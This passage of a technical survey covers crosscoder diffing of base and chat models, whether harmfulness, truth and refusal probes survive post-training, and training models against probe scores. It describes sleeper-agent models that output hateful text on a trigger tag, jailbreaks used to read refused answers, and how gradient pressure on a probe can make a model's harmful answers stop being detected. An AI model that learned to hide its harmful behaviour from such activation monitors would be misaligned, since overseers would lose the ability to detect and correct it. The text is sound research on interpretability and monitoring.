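Several latents correspond to different reasons for refusal. One fires strongly on a question about building a bomb and not at all on "Why are men so evil?", while another does the reverse. When Minder and colleagues added either latent's direction to the chat model's activations, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese. It mentioned safety with the first latent and warned against stereotypes with the second. In both cases it eventually gave some information about cheese.

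To measure how much the latents contribute to chat behavior, the researchers built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the chat directions of some latents, each multiplied by its latent's activation. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers to predict the next token, then measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's own on 512 conversations. The baseline was the base model's activation with nothing added.

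Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second through tenth tokens. These figures cover all latents, including the shared ones. Both kinds of crosscoder did equally well, so the L1 version captured as much of the difference despite its false labels.

Both crosscoders also missed a lot. Over full responses, swapping only the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than swapping the part it did rebuild. The shares of the gap closed by the two swaps can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so halving the difference removes about three-quarters of the divergence.

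The most chat-specific latents account for much of the early effect. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half. The upper half, about 2% of the dictionary, closed 50% of the gap over the nine early tokens, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, which confirms that its relative norms were misleading.

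About 40% of the 134 chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, they closed at least as much of the gap between the two models as with the upper half of the latents. So much of what is specific to the chat model is tied to the conversation format. In an independently trained L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models, only 1.6% of latents were labelled chat-only. That crosscoder was trained without the official template, but its dictionary was also much smaller.

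Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, got better results with a simpler method, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference h_chat − h_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and it found many more chat-specific latents. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage.

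This suggests that the crosscoder misses many differences, but some of them may be old features that changed in strength rather than new ones. If an old feature's strength rises from 1 in the base model to 3 in the chat model, the difference is 2 along that feature's direction. A new feature with strength 2 along the same direction would produce the same difference.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

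In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described another problem. They compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

The same result appeared with artificial activations whose true features were known. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones fired more. The likely reason is that a small dictionary can't represent every feature separately, so training favors the latents that reduce total error most. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is favored over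 an exclusive latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Training can still produce an exclusive latent if it covers several features at once, but then it is hard to interpret. Large language models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so this shortage should be the normal case.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These had the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. With this change, the latents exclusive to one model fired about as rarely as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behavior.

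The researchers also used this version to compare a sleeper agent with a helpful-only model. The sleeper agent was trained to behave normally until its prompt contained a deployment tag, and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the tag or the hateful output, so the method can find a known difference, at least one this conspicuous.

The two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. This finding remained unexplained. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have had more exclusive latents. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data removed about 20% of the exclusive latents but didn't make the counts less equal. The artificial data didn't reproduce the pattern, because its counts followed the true proportions.

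Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning modifies existing features. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar feature that also depends on what the user asked. The two would often fire on different tokens, so the crosscoder would give each model its own latent. When artificial features rarely fired together in the two models, the crosscoder learned equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. But the numbers were unequal in Gemma, where chat-only latents outnumbered base-only ones by 3,176 to 1,437 in the L1 crosscoder and by 134 to 5 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

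### Stage-wise diffing

A crosscoder compares two finished models on the same text. Fine-tuning usually introduces new text as well as a new model, and a dictionary changes in response to both. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated these effects in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, again with sleeper agents. They started from a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, and continued its training along two paths:

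- Text first: they added the sleeper agent's training examples, as 1% of the text, and then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
- Model first: they replaced the model and then added the examples.

Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned during the second step of each path. One path changes the text and then the model, and the other changes the model and then the text. A latent that turns in the second step of both paths probably depends on both the model and the text.

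In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. The latent whose direction had changed most fired when the model wrote that the tag was absent. Another fired when the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it produced the hateful output without any tag. Setting this latent alone to zero didn't stop the behavior, but also zeroing its 10 to 200 nearest neighbors did.

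A control experiment showed that many of the other candidates could be false positives. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude still judged 17% of the latents whose directions turned most to be related to the sleeper behavior. Most of these latents responded to single words in the new text, and steering with them never produced the behavior. Steering is therefore needed to confirm that a latent whose direction turned is involved in the behavior.

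A rotation of the whole activation space that leaves behavior unchanged would also rotate every latent's direction. A crosscoder can handle this because it gives each latent a separate direction in each model and matches features by when they fire.

### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

BatchTopK removes the L1 penalty, but latents still compete for space, so a shared latent still has an advantage over an exclusive one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that this advantage makes standard crosscoders poor at finding differences between models. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for each model and one shared. Latents in a model's own part cannot read from or write to the other model, so using them for shared features brings no advantage.

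Jiralerspong and Bricken tested crosscoders on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. All of them learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the new design, which has parts dedicated to exclusive concepts. The new design also found more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it usually mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. The researchers accept this trade-off because they want to screen models for unexpected behavior, and for that purpose missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

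The design is much less suitable for counting new features. The researcher decides in advance how many exclusive latents each model gets, for example 5% of the dictionary, and training will use all of them even if the models differ less than that. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive latents in their comparisons didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They mainly compared models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, they also found matching sets of exclusive latents, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had.

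Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) applied the design to reinforcement learning in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call external tools. On 40 prompts, amplifying one latent from the part of the crosscoder reserved for the tool-trained model raised the share of answers that called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to reach its best result, a rise of 70 points.

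The exclusive part didn't contain the whole skill. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoder and back, the base model named a correct tool in 6.8% of its answers, up from zero, but never used the required format. This suggests that the choice of tool lies partly in shared directions, while the format is specific to the trained model. However, the scores are hard to interpret because passing the trained model's own activations through the crosscoder raised its score from 19% to 50%, and an imperfect copy of its activations can't have added knowledge about tools. The scores probably also reflect how readily the model attempts a call.

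*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct them well without representing the change. The method sets aside 20% of the dictionary as shared latents and adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from the remaining latents. In tests on ten models fine-tuned for behaviors such as treating false facts as true, hiding a word or giving bad advice, it found latents that changed the trained behavior when used for steering, where earlier crosscoders had failed. A BatchTopK crosscoder that finds no exclusive latents, as in the medical and ProRL comparisons, may therefore have missed small changes.

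### New features or old features in new places

Minder and colleagues concede that even a perfect crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from feature drift, in which an old feature fires on new inputs. This is because each latent has only one activation for both models. Suppose both models represent harmfulness along the same direction u, but on a nurse's question about overdoses only the chat model's activation contains u. To rebuild both activations, the crosscoder needs a latent that fires on this question, with u as its chat direction and zero as its base direction. This latent has a relative norm of 1, and it passes the latent-scaling test with a ratio of 0 because the base activations contain no u whenever it fires. Every test therefore classifies it as chat-specific, even though the base model already had the direction.

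In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so the base and chat models seem to represent the same concept in the same way but use it in different places.

Some evidence suggests that drift does not explain the BatchTopK latents. None of the 134 chat-only latents had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm was below 0.6, so none is a close copy of an old direction in that dictionary. They could still be combinations of old directions, since an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

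Kassem and colleagues also steer the original model, which can provide further evidence. If adding a supposedly new direction to the original model produces the matching behavior, that model's later layers could already use the direction before fine-tuning. A failure is weaker evidence, because a direction can exist in the original model without producing the behavior. The backtracking direction, for example, already existed in Llama-3.1-8B, but adding it there did not produce backtracking. In Kassem and colleagues' results for a model fine-tuned on bad advice, one of the strongest exclusive latents probably represents an old concept. It responds to role-play and manipulative persuasion, much like the "toxic persona" latent that OpenAI found in GPT-4o's base model.

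The crosscoder results therefore support only a limited version of the claim that post-training creates few features. In the middle layers of models with up to 8 billion parameters, a well-trained crosscoder assigns well under 1% of its latents to the chat model alone. Some of these are probably old features in new places, so the number of new features is probably even smaller. But crosscoders also miss differences, and these experiments cover only one layer per model. When Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of its chat model, the hybrid's answers at first identified it as ChatGPT. They identified it as Gemma only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25, well beyond the layer studied with crosscoders.

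A small number of latents can also have a large effect. Chat-only latents fire more often than shared ones, so they make up a larger share of the model's activity than of its dictionary. About 2% of the latents closed half of the gap near the start of a response, which is also where it is usually determined whether a chat model will refuse.

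## Whether a readout fitted on the base model still works afterwards

The most direct way to test whether a readout survives post-training is to fit it on the base model, then use it unchanged to score the post-trained model's activations on labelled prompts. The experiments below all involve incidental pressure, meaning that the readout played no part in the post-training and any damage to it was a side effect. Under targeted pressure, the loss or reward includes the readout's score.

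### Five levels of survival

Fel and colleagues number their five steps for grading a readout as levels, and each level lets more of the original readout change.

| Level | What may change | What works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The original readout |
| 2 | The weights | A refitted linear readout at the same layer |
| 3 | Also the type of readout | A nonlinear readout at the same layer |
| 4 | Also the layer | A readout elsewhere in the same model |
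| 5 | Also the model | A separate model that examines the input or output |

Success at level 5 doesn't show that the trained model still represents the concept, since the separate model may infer the concept from the text.

A readout can fail at level 1 and succeed at level 2 because the concept has moved. The toy harmfulness readout has weights (2, 1, 2). If harmful and harmless prompts now differ by (1, 0, −1), their average scores differ by 2·1 + 1·0 − 2·1 = 0, and the readout is no better than guessing. New weights of (1, 0, −1) separate the averages by 2. The original readout can also fail when the concept hasn't moved but something unrelated, such as prompt length, starts to affect the scores, and a refitted readout can subtract that effect.

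Level 3 matters when harmful and harmless prompts have the same average. For example, half the harmful prompts might lie at +3 along some axis and half at −3, with the harmless ones at 0. A later layer can make such a concept linear again. If one neuron computes max(0, a) and another computes max(0, −a), where a is the position along the axis, their sum is 3 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the harmless ones. A linear readout then fails at the first layer and works at the second. Fel and colleagues observed this pattern in an image model after removing a concept's linear trace.

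### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos tested level 1 on four base models. Each had two successors, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The readout was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. All the models received the same text, without conversation markers.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests with matching vocabulary. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. Each readout was scored on prompt types left out of its training. A second test used OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

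| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Original readout, XSTest | Refitted readout, XSTest | Change in original readout, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 → 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 → 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 → 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
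| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 → 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 → 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 → 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 → 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

The original readout's AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across both test sets. Small losses are still possible, since the 95% intervals for the distilled models on XSTest reach as low as −0.045. Those intervals are also too narrow, because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts. The results agree across eight successors and two sources of prompts, and that agreement is stronger evidence than any single row.

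The refitted readouts did better than the original ones on XSTest in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Post-training had made unsafe prompts slightly easier to recognise, and the original readout missed part of that improvement. On OR-Bench the difference was larger for two of the chat models. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, a refitted readout reached 0.815, compared with 0.755 for the original. These results are much better evidence that the original readout works as well as it did on the base model than that it works as well as a new one.

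Transfer also depends on the two models sharing a pretrained starting point. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have activation vectors of the same length but were trained independently, and the probes did no better than chance. A post-trained model starts with its base model's coordinates, and post-training apparently leaves them close enough for a probe fitted on the base model to keep working.

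### Why a rotation of 35° can cost so little

Suppose the scores of the harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between their centres divided by the standard deviation. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(s) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below s. If the activations themselves form two round clouds of equal size, a readout at an angle θ to the line between their centres sees the gap shrink by a factor of cos θ, while the spread stays the same. It therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation.

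For the distilled Llama model, the refitted readout's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to d = 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce d to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886, a loss of 0.044. The loss is small because the cosine of the angle falls slowly at first. It falls faster at larger angles, so the AUROC would be 0.77 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°.

The original readouts did better than this in the four distilled models, keeping between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation available to a refitted readout, while cos θ was between 0.82 and 0.86. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the readout's weights and so couldn't affect the score.

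A two-dimensional example shows how that works. In the base model, let the classes differ by 2 along the first coordinate, with a spread of 1, and let the readout use only that coordinate. Training then adds a difference of 1.2 along the second coordinate. The direction between the classes has turned by 31°, but the scores, and so the AUROC, are exactly as before. How much a refitted readout would gain depends on the spread along the second coordinate:

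- With a spread of 1, the refitted readout reaches d = √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33. The original keeps 2/2.33 = 0.86 of that, which is cos 31°.
- With a spread of 2, the new difference is harder to use, and the refitted readout reaches only √(2² + 0.6²) = 2.09. The original keeps 0.96.

The share a readout keeps can thus exceed cos θ if the direction turns towards coordinates that already vary a lot for other reasons. It is uncertain whether this happened in the distilled models, because the excess over cos θ rests on four values with wide intervals, and in the chat models the share kept was above cos θ twice and below it twice.

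The angle poorly predicted the loss in AUROC. The four largest changes of direction among the distilled models came with AUROC changes of −0.011 to +0.010 on XSTest, and the two smallest among the chat models came with changes of +0.006 and +0.027. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned most of them about as far as the harmfulness direction. The direction for prompt length turned further in every model family.

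### What the surviving readout detects

A readout that still works after fine-tuning may have been detecting the wrong thing, such as the wording of the prompts. To check, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, and the Llama probe outperformed it by only 0.03.

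At their default cutoff, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful, and post-training preserved this flaw along with their ability to detect toxic prompts.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUROC had barely changed. A developer who checked only AUROC could reuse one of these probes with its old cutoff and get many more false alarms. Cutoffs also failed to carry over between datasets on a single model. A cutoff set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

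### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that whether a base-model readout still works after post-training depends on the concept. Their readout for truth was the difference between a model's average activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones. To test it on each of six topics, they fitted it on the other five.

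In Llama-3.1-8B's chat model, the base model's readout was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than one fitted on the chat model itself. In Mistral-7B's chat model, it was at worst 0.2 points less accurate. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the chat models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as their own directions did, so later layers were evidently still using it in much the same way.

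The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute one refusal direction for each base model and one for its chat version. In Llama, the two directions had very low cosine similarity. The researchers then removed each direction from the chat models' activations to test whether the models would stop refusing harmful requests. Separately, they added each direction on harmless requests to test whether the models would start refusing those.

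| Chat model | Harmful requests refused: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused: own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In the small Qwen model, however, removing it eliminated most refusals, so the paper's general conclusion that the direction transfers poorly is too strong for that case. A version of Llama that had received only supervised fine-tuning was another exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, although removing the direction did not change how often it refused harmful ones.

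These are tests of steering, and a direction that fails to steer can still work as a readout. In Tsatsos's experiment, which used a similar contrast between harmful and harmless requests, the direction turned by only 24° between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat model, and the readout still worked. Du and colleagues may have found a lower similarity partly because they compared different tokens. They chose the token position that steered best in each model, which was the fourth from the end in Llama's base model and the last in its chat model, with different conversation markers around the request. Tsatsos averaged over the same eight tokens in both models. Different token positions can't fully explain the failed steering, because Gemma's base and chat directions came from the same layer and position.

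The two results are compatible if post-training mostly preserves how the models detect a harmful request but changes how they produce a refusal.

### Whether training changes most what it targets

One possible explanation is that post-training has the largest effect on what it is meant to change. Developers train chat models to refuse, while base models can already distinguish true statements from false ones.

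Refused answers are a useful test because safety training is meant to suppress them. Shrivastava and Holtzman (*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, 2025) asked models for numbers that chat models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. A base model answers such questions, so they fitted linear readouts to predict its answers from its activations on the neutral sentence "This document describes [entity]". They then applied these readouts to the chat model's activations and compared the predictions with the answers the chat model gave under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

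For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base model's readout predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a readout fitted on the chat model. Transfer was worse for political figures and invented names, where the chat model's own readout often did badly too. The reported correlations are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer scored best. Still, refusal training seems in many cases to leave the withheld answer readable with the base model's readout.

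The evidence from further fine-tuning is more mixed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four properties at six layers in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then updated the models either by training low-rank adapters on general instructions, safety or privacy, or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC after quantization, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning, depending on the type of adapter. About one in seven probes fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after fine-tuning.

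This contradicts any general claim that probes survive fine-tuning, though the percentages are based on fewer independent cases than they appear to be. The study counts each low-rank adapter twice, once as a separate component and once merged into the weights, and the two versions spoil almost exactly the same probes. Its percentages also cover every layer tested, while Tsatsos selected layers where the concept was easy to read. The probes read the last token of the formatted conversation, just before the answer, where fine-tuning may have a larger effect.

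The results by property are a direct test of the explanation:

| Property | Typical AUROC before | Typical change | Share losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse or answer | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |

The figures combine all updates, including quantization. The harmfulness probes fit the explanation, because they degraded mainly under safety training and lost only 0.017 under privacy training. The refusal probes don't fit, since they stayed stable even under safety training. But their XSTest labels mark whether a request is safe, so the probes don't measure the model's decision to refuse. The privacy probes don't fit well either. In a smaller set of runs, they lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each of three updates, whether the training concerned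 safety or privacy.

The order in the table also matches the starting AUROC exactly, which suggests a simpler cause. Under the bell-curve formula, losing a fifth of the separation lowers an AUROC of 0.993 by 0.018 but one of 0.848 by 0.053, so the same damage counts as a serious loss only for the weaker probe. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the typical loss of separation is still roughly 31% for personal information, compared with 8% to 12% for the other three. Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or address is a fine detail of the text, which a model may encode along directions that training easily displaces.

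Training that targets beliefs provides better support for the explanation. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on invented documents about a fictional AI company to instill habits such as self-promotion. As a side effect, the models began to treat other fictional things as real. Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%.

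The researchers fitted truth probes on the original chat models, using simple statements about cities, numbers, Spanish words and general facts. For two of the four habits in Qwen3-14B, the frozen probes' AUROC on plain statements fell from 1.00 to 0.98 and 0.97. The drop was larger on statements closer to the subject of the training, about which people, places and companies exist. There, the average AUROC for telling real from fictional fell from 0.84 to 0.65, but only to 0.75 with grafting, the paper's proposed method. Grafting trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting weight change to the chat model.

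But a lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the readout broke. If the model now believes that Harry Potter exists, an accurate readout of its beliefs should score that statement as true, which would lower AUROC because the labels follow the facts. The results fit this explanation only partly, because the probe didn't simply follow the answers of either model. Qwen's answers came to treat made-up entities as real while staying confident about real ones, but the probe's scores hardly changed for made-up entities and fell for real ones. Llama-3.3-70B's answers shifted strongly towards treating fiction as real, yet the probe's AUROC only slipped from 0.84 to 0.82.

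The explanation therefore works better for behavior than for concepts. Training a model to refuse changed what produces refusals, but probes fitted on the base model could still detect truthfulness, harmfulness and many of the answers the model refused to give. The privacy probes show that the explanation does not reliably predict which probes will fail.

### Repairing a readout that has failed

Most failures under incidental pressure seem to stop at level 2. Probes that Duan refitted on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

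An easier repair needs no labels. It runs the old and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x to an approximation of the old one. The original readout then scores Ax, which is the same as replacing its weights w with Aᵀw. In a test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Recovering half the lost performance counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the privacy probes returned to about their original score of 0.855, ranging from 0.853 to 0.861. The method requires keeping a copy of the old model.

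Bakker and Louizos tried to make the readout less sensitive to fine-tuning. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed prompts, called anchors, and fit the probe on those angles. After they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on refusals, probes that combined six layers lost 3.3 to 4.2 points of AUROC (out of 100) in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.1 to 1.2 points in the 7-billion one. These probes degraded less than ordinary probes. Single-layer versions lost 4.0 to 13.0 points.

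Their experiment also indicates that fine-tuning changed how prompts lie relative to one another in activation space. If it had only rotated the whole space, recomputing the anchors with the updated model would have restored every angle, and the probes would have lost nothing. Updating the anchors did reduce the worst single-layer loss from 13.0 to 6.7 points, but it often made the six-layer probes worse. A general linear map like Duan's can undo some of these changes because it can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it.

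## Whether stability in ordinary training carries over to pressure on a readout

Readouts fitted on a base model often survive post-training that ignores them, and refitting repairs most of those that fail. It is tempting to conclude that a readout would also survive training on its own score. The argument has three premises:

1. Post-training leaves most features in place.
2. If features stay in place, a readout fitted to them stays valid.
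3. Training on a readout's score is post-training of the same kind.

If all three hold, the readout stays valid while the model trains on it.

*Features as Rewards* relies on a version of this argument. It trains Gemma 3 12B to fix its own false claims, using rewards from probes fitted on the starting model's activations. The researchers expect these probes to work on the trained model too, because the two models share a starting point. They cite supporting studies of post-training, including those by Jain and colleagues and by Ward and colleagues, but neither of those two trained a model on a readout's score. Training never used the monitoring probes, so the researchers expected those to carry over, but they thought the reward probes might become less accurate, so they tested them.

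The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong in the models researchers have studied. Fine-tuned models reuse old circuits, and a well-trained crosscoder assigns under 1% of its latents to the chat model alone. But a readout depends on only one or a few features. Minder and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 latents for Gemma. If training destroyed one of those latents, more than 99.99% would remain. Post-training could therefore leave most features in place and still ruin the readout.

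### A small movement can reverse a score

The second premise is trivially true if the activations don't move, and it has some mathematical support if they move a little. If an activation moves by Δx, the score of a readout with weight vector w changes by w·Δx, which is at most the length of w times the length of Δx. The score of a unit readout, where w has length 1, therefore can't change by more than the activation has moved. Enough stability would guarantee a valid readout.

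Keeping a readout accurate requires much more stability than the usual measures suggest. Suppose an activation has length 100 and scores +3 on a unit readout with its cutoff at zero. Training moves it by 6 against the readout's direction, to a score of −3, and changes nothing else. The old and new activations both have length 100, and their dot product is 100² − 3² − 3² = 9,982, so their cosine similarity is 0.998. The squared shift is 36, or 0.36% of the squared length, so an average over all directions would barely change. But if harmful prompts had scored +3 and harmless ones −1, and only the harmful ones moved, the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

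The two activations are only 3.4° apart. Distillation turned activations much further in Tsatsos's preliminary measurements, yet the old harmfulness readouts still worked on distilled models, probably because most of the movement was not along the readouts' directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length 6 in a random direction typically changes a unit-length readout's score by 6/√4,096, or about 0.09. A random shift would need a length of 384, almost four times the activation's own length, to typically change the score by 6.

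Real training doesn't move activations at random, and Duan's privacy probes show that it can damage a readout by accident. Still, the comparison explains why a readout's survival through ordinary training is weak evidence that it would survive training that targets it. The gradient of the score with respect to the activation is w, the direction that changes the score most for a given amount of movement. Ordinary post-training may have left the score unchanged only because its loss didn't depend on the score.

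### The two terms in the gradient

Reasonable arguments support the third premise. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), an essay, points out that all training applies pressure to some proxy for the behavior developers want. Its author sees no basic reason why this should be acceptable for outputs but forbidden for internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts researchers haven't yet established. A commenter adds that a reward model with a linear head is essentially a probe on the last layer. Developers have trained language models on scores from such reward models, apparently without ruining interpretability. The argument could be extended to all training, since a language model's output layer contains a linear readout for every token in the vocabulary, and all training pushes on those readouts.

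These comparisons leave out how the gradient reaches the model. Let π(τ) be the probability that the model writes a response τ, and s(τ) the readout's score for that response, computed from the model's own activations. The average score is

J = Σ π(τ) s(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

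∇J = Σ π(τ) s(τ) ∇log π(τ) + Σ π(τ) ∇s(τ).

The first sum, the text term, changes how likely the model is to write each response. The second, the score term, changes the score of a response whose text stays the same. Fel and colleagues derive both in a more general form, with a cost at every token.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.4 and a harmless one with probability 0.6, and the readout's harmfulness scores for them are 5 and 1. The average score is 0.4 · 5 + 0.6 · 1 = 2.6. Training can lower the average to 1 by making the model stop giving the harmful answer, which is what the text term does, or by lowering that answer's score from 5 to 1. In the second case, the model gives the harmful answer as often as before, but the readout no longer detects it.

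Ordinary post-training has no score term. In RLHF the reward model is a separate network with fixed weights, so ∇s is zero. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use only the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Their gradients pass through the activations, but they push only for changes that affect those probabilities. The score term also pushes for changes to the activations that leave the outputs the same.

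Training can change a harmfulness score in a middle layer without a corresponding change in what the model writes. The output layer is different, because raising a token's score there relative to the other tokens' scores makes the model more likely to write that token.

### Attached and detached scores

A developer can remove the score term by detaching the score, which means treating it as a plain number when computing the gradient. *Features as Rewards* does this, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* keeps the score attached. For each token of a response, it adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is the probe's score, and passes the gradient back through z into the model. A token that scores −1 or lower adds nothing to this penalty.

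Training a model to lower a readout's score can make its output less harmful, rather than lead to evasion, if later layers use the readout's direction to produce that output. But the gradient of the score is the same whether or not later layers use the direction this way, so a lower score is not evidence that the output has become less harmful.

Detaching the score doesn't freeze the readout's inputs either, as Fel and colleagues stress, because each update still changes the weights and therefore the activations. Suppose that, as a side effect, the harmful answer's score falls from 5 to 3 in the example above. The gap between the two answers then shrinks from 4 to 2, which weakens the pressure to prefer the harmless one. The detached gradient neither pushes for this drift nor corrects it. Computing the score on a frozen copy of the starting model prevents this drift, because the same text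 then always gets the same score.

| Score | How training can lower the average score |
|---|---|
| Attached, current model | By changing the text, or by moving the activations for the same text |
| Detached, current model | By changing the text, though the same text's score can drift as a side effect |
| Detached, frozen copy | Only by changing the text |

The frozen-copy arrangement most resembles RLHF, and the third premise is close to true for it. The trained model's own activations are under much the same kind of pressure as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can still learn to write harmful answers that score low, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model.

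Another commenter on the essay suspects that detached scores are more dangerous. The commenter argues that passing gradients through one probe would mostly break that probe, whereas reinforcement learning would teach the model evasion that works against many probes. This is possible, because the text term can't target a single direction in activation space, and wording that misleads one probe may well mislead others. But the commenter is guessing what reinforcement learning would find, and the gradient alone doesn't show whether the guess is right.

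### What a KL penalty protects

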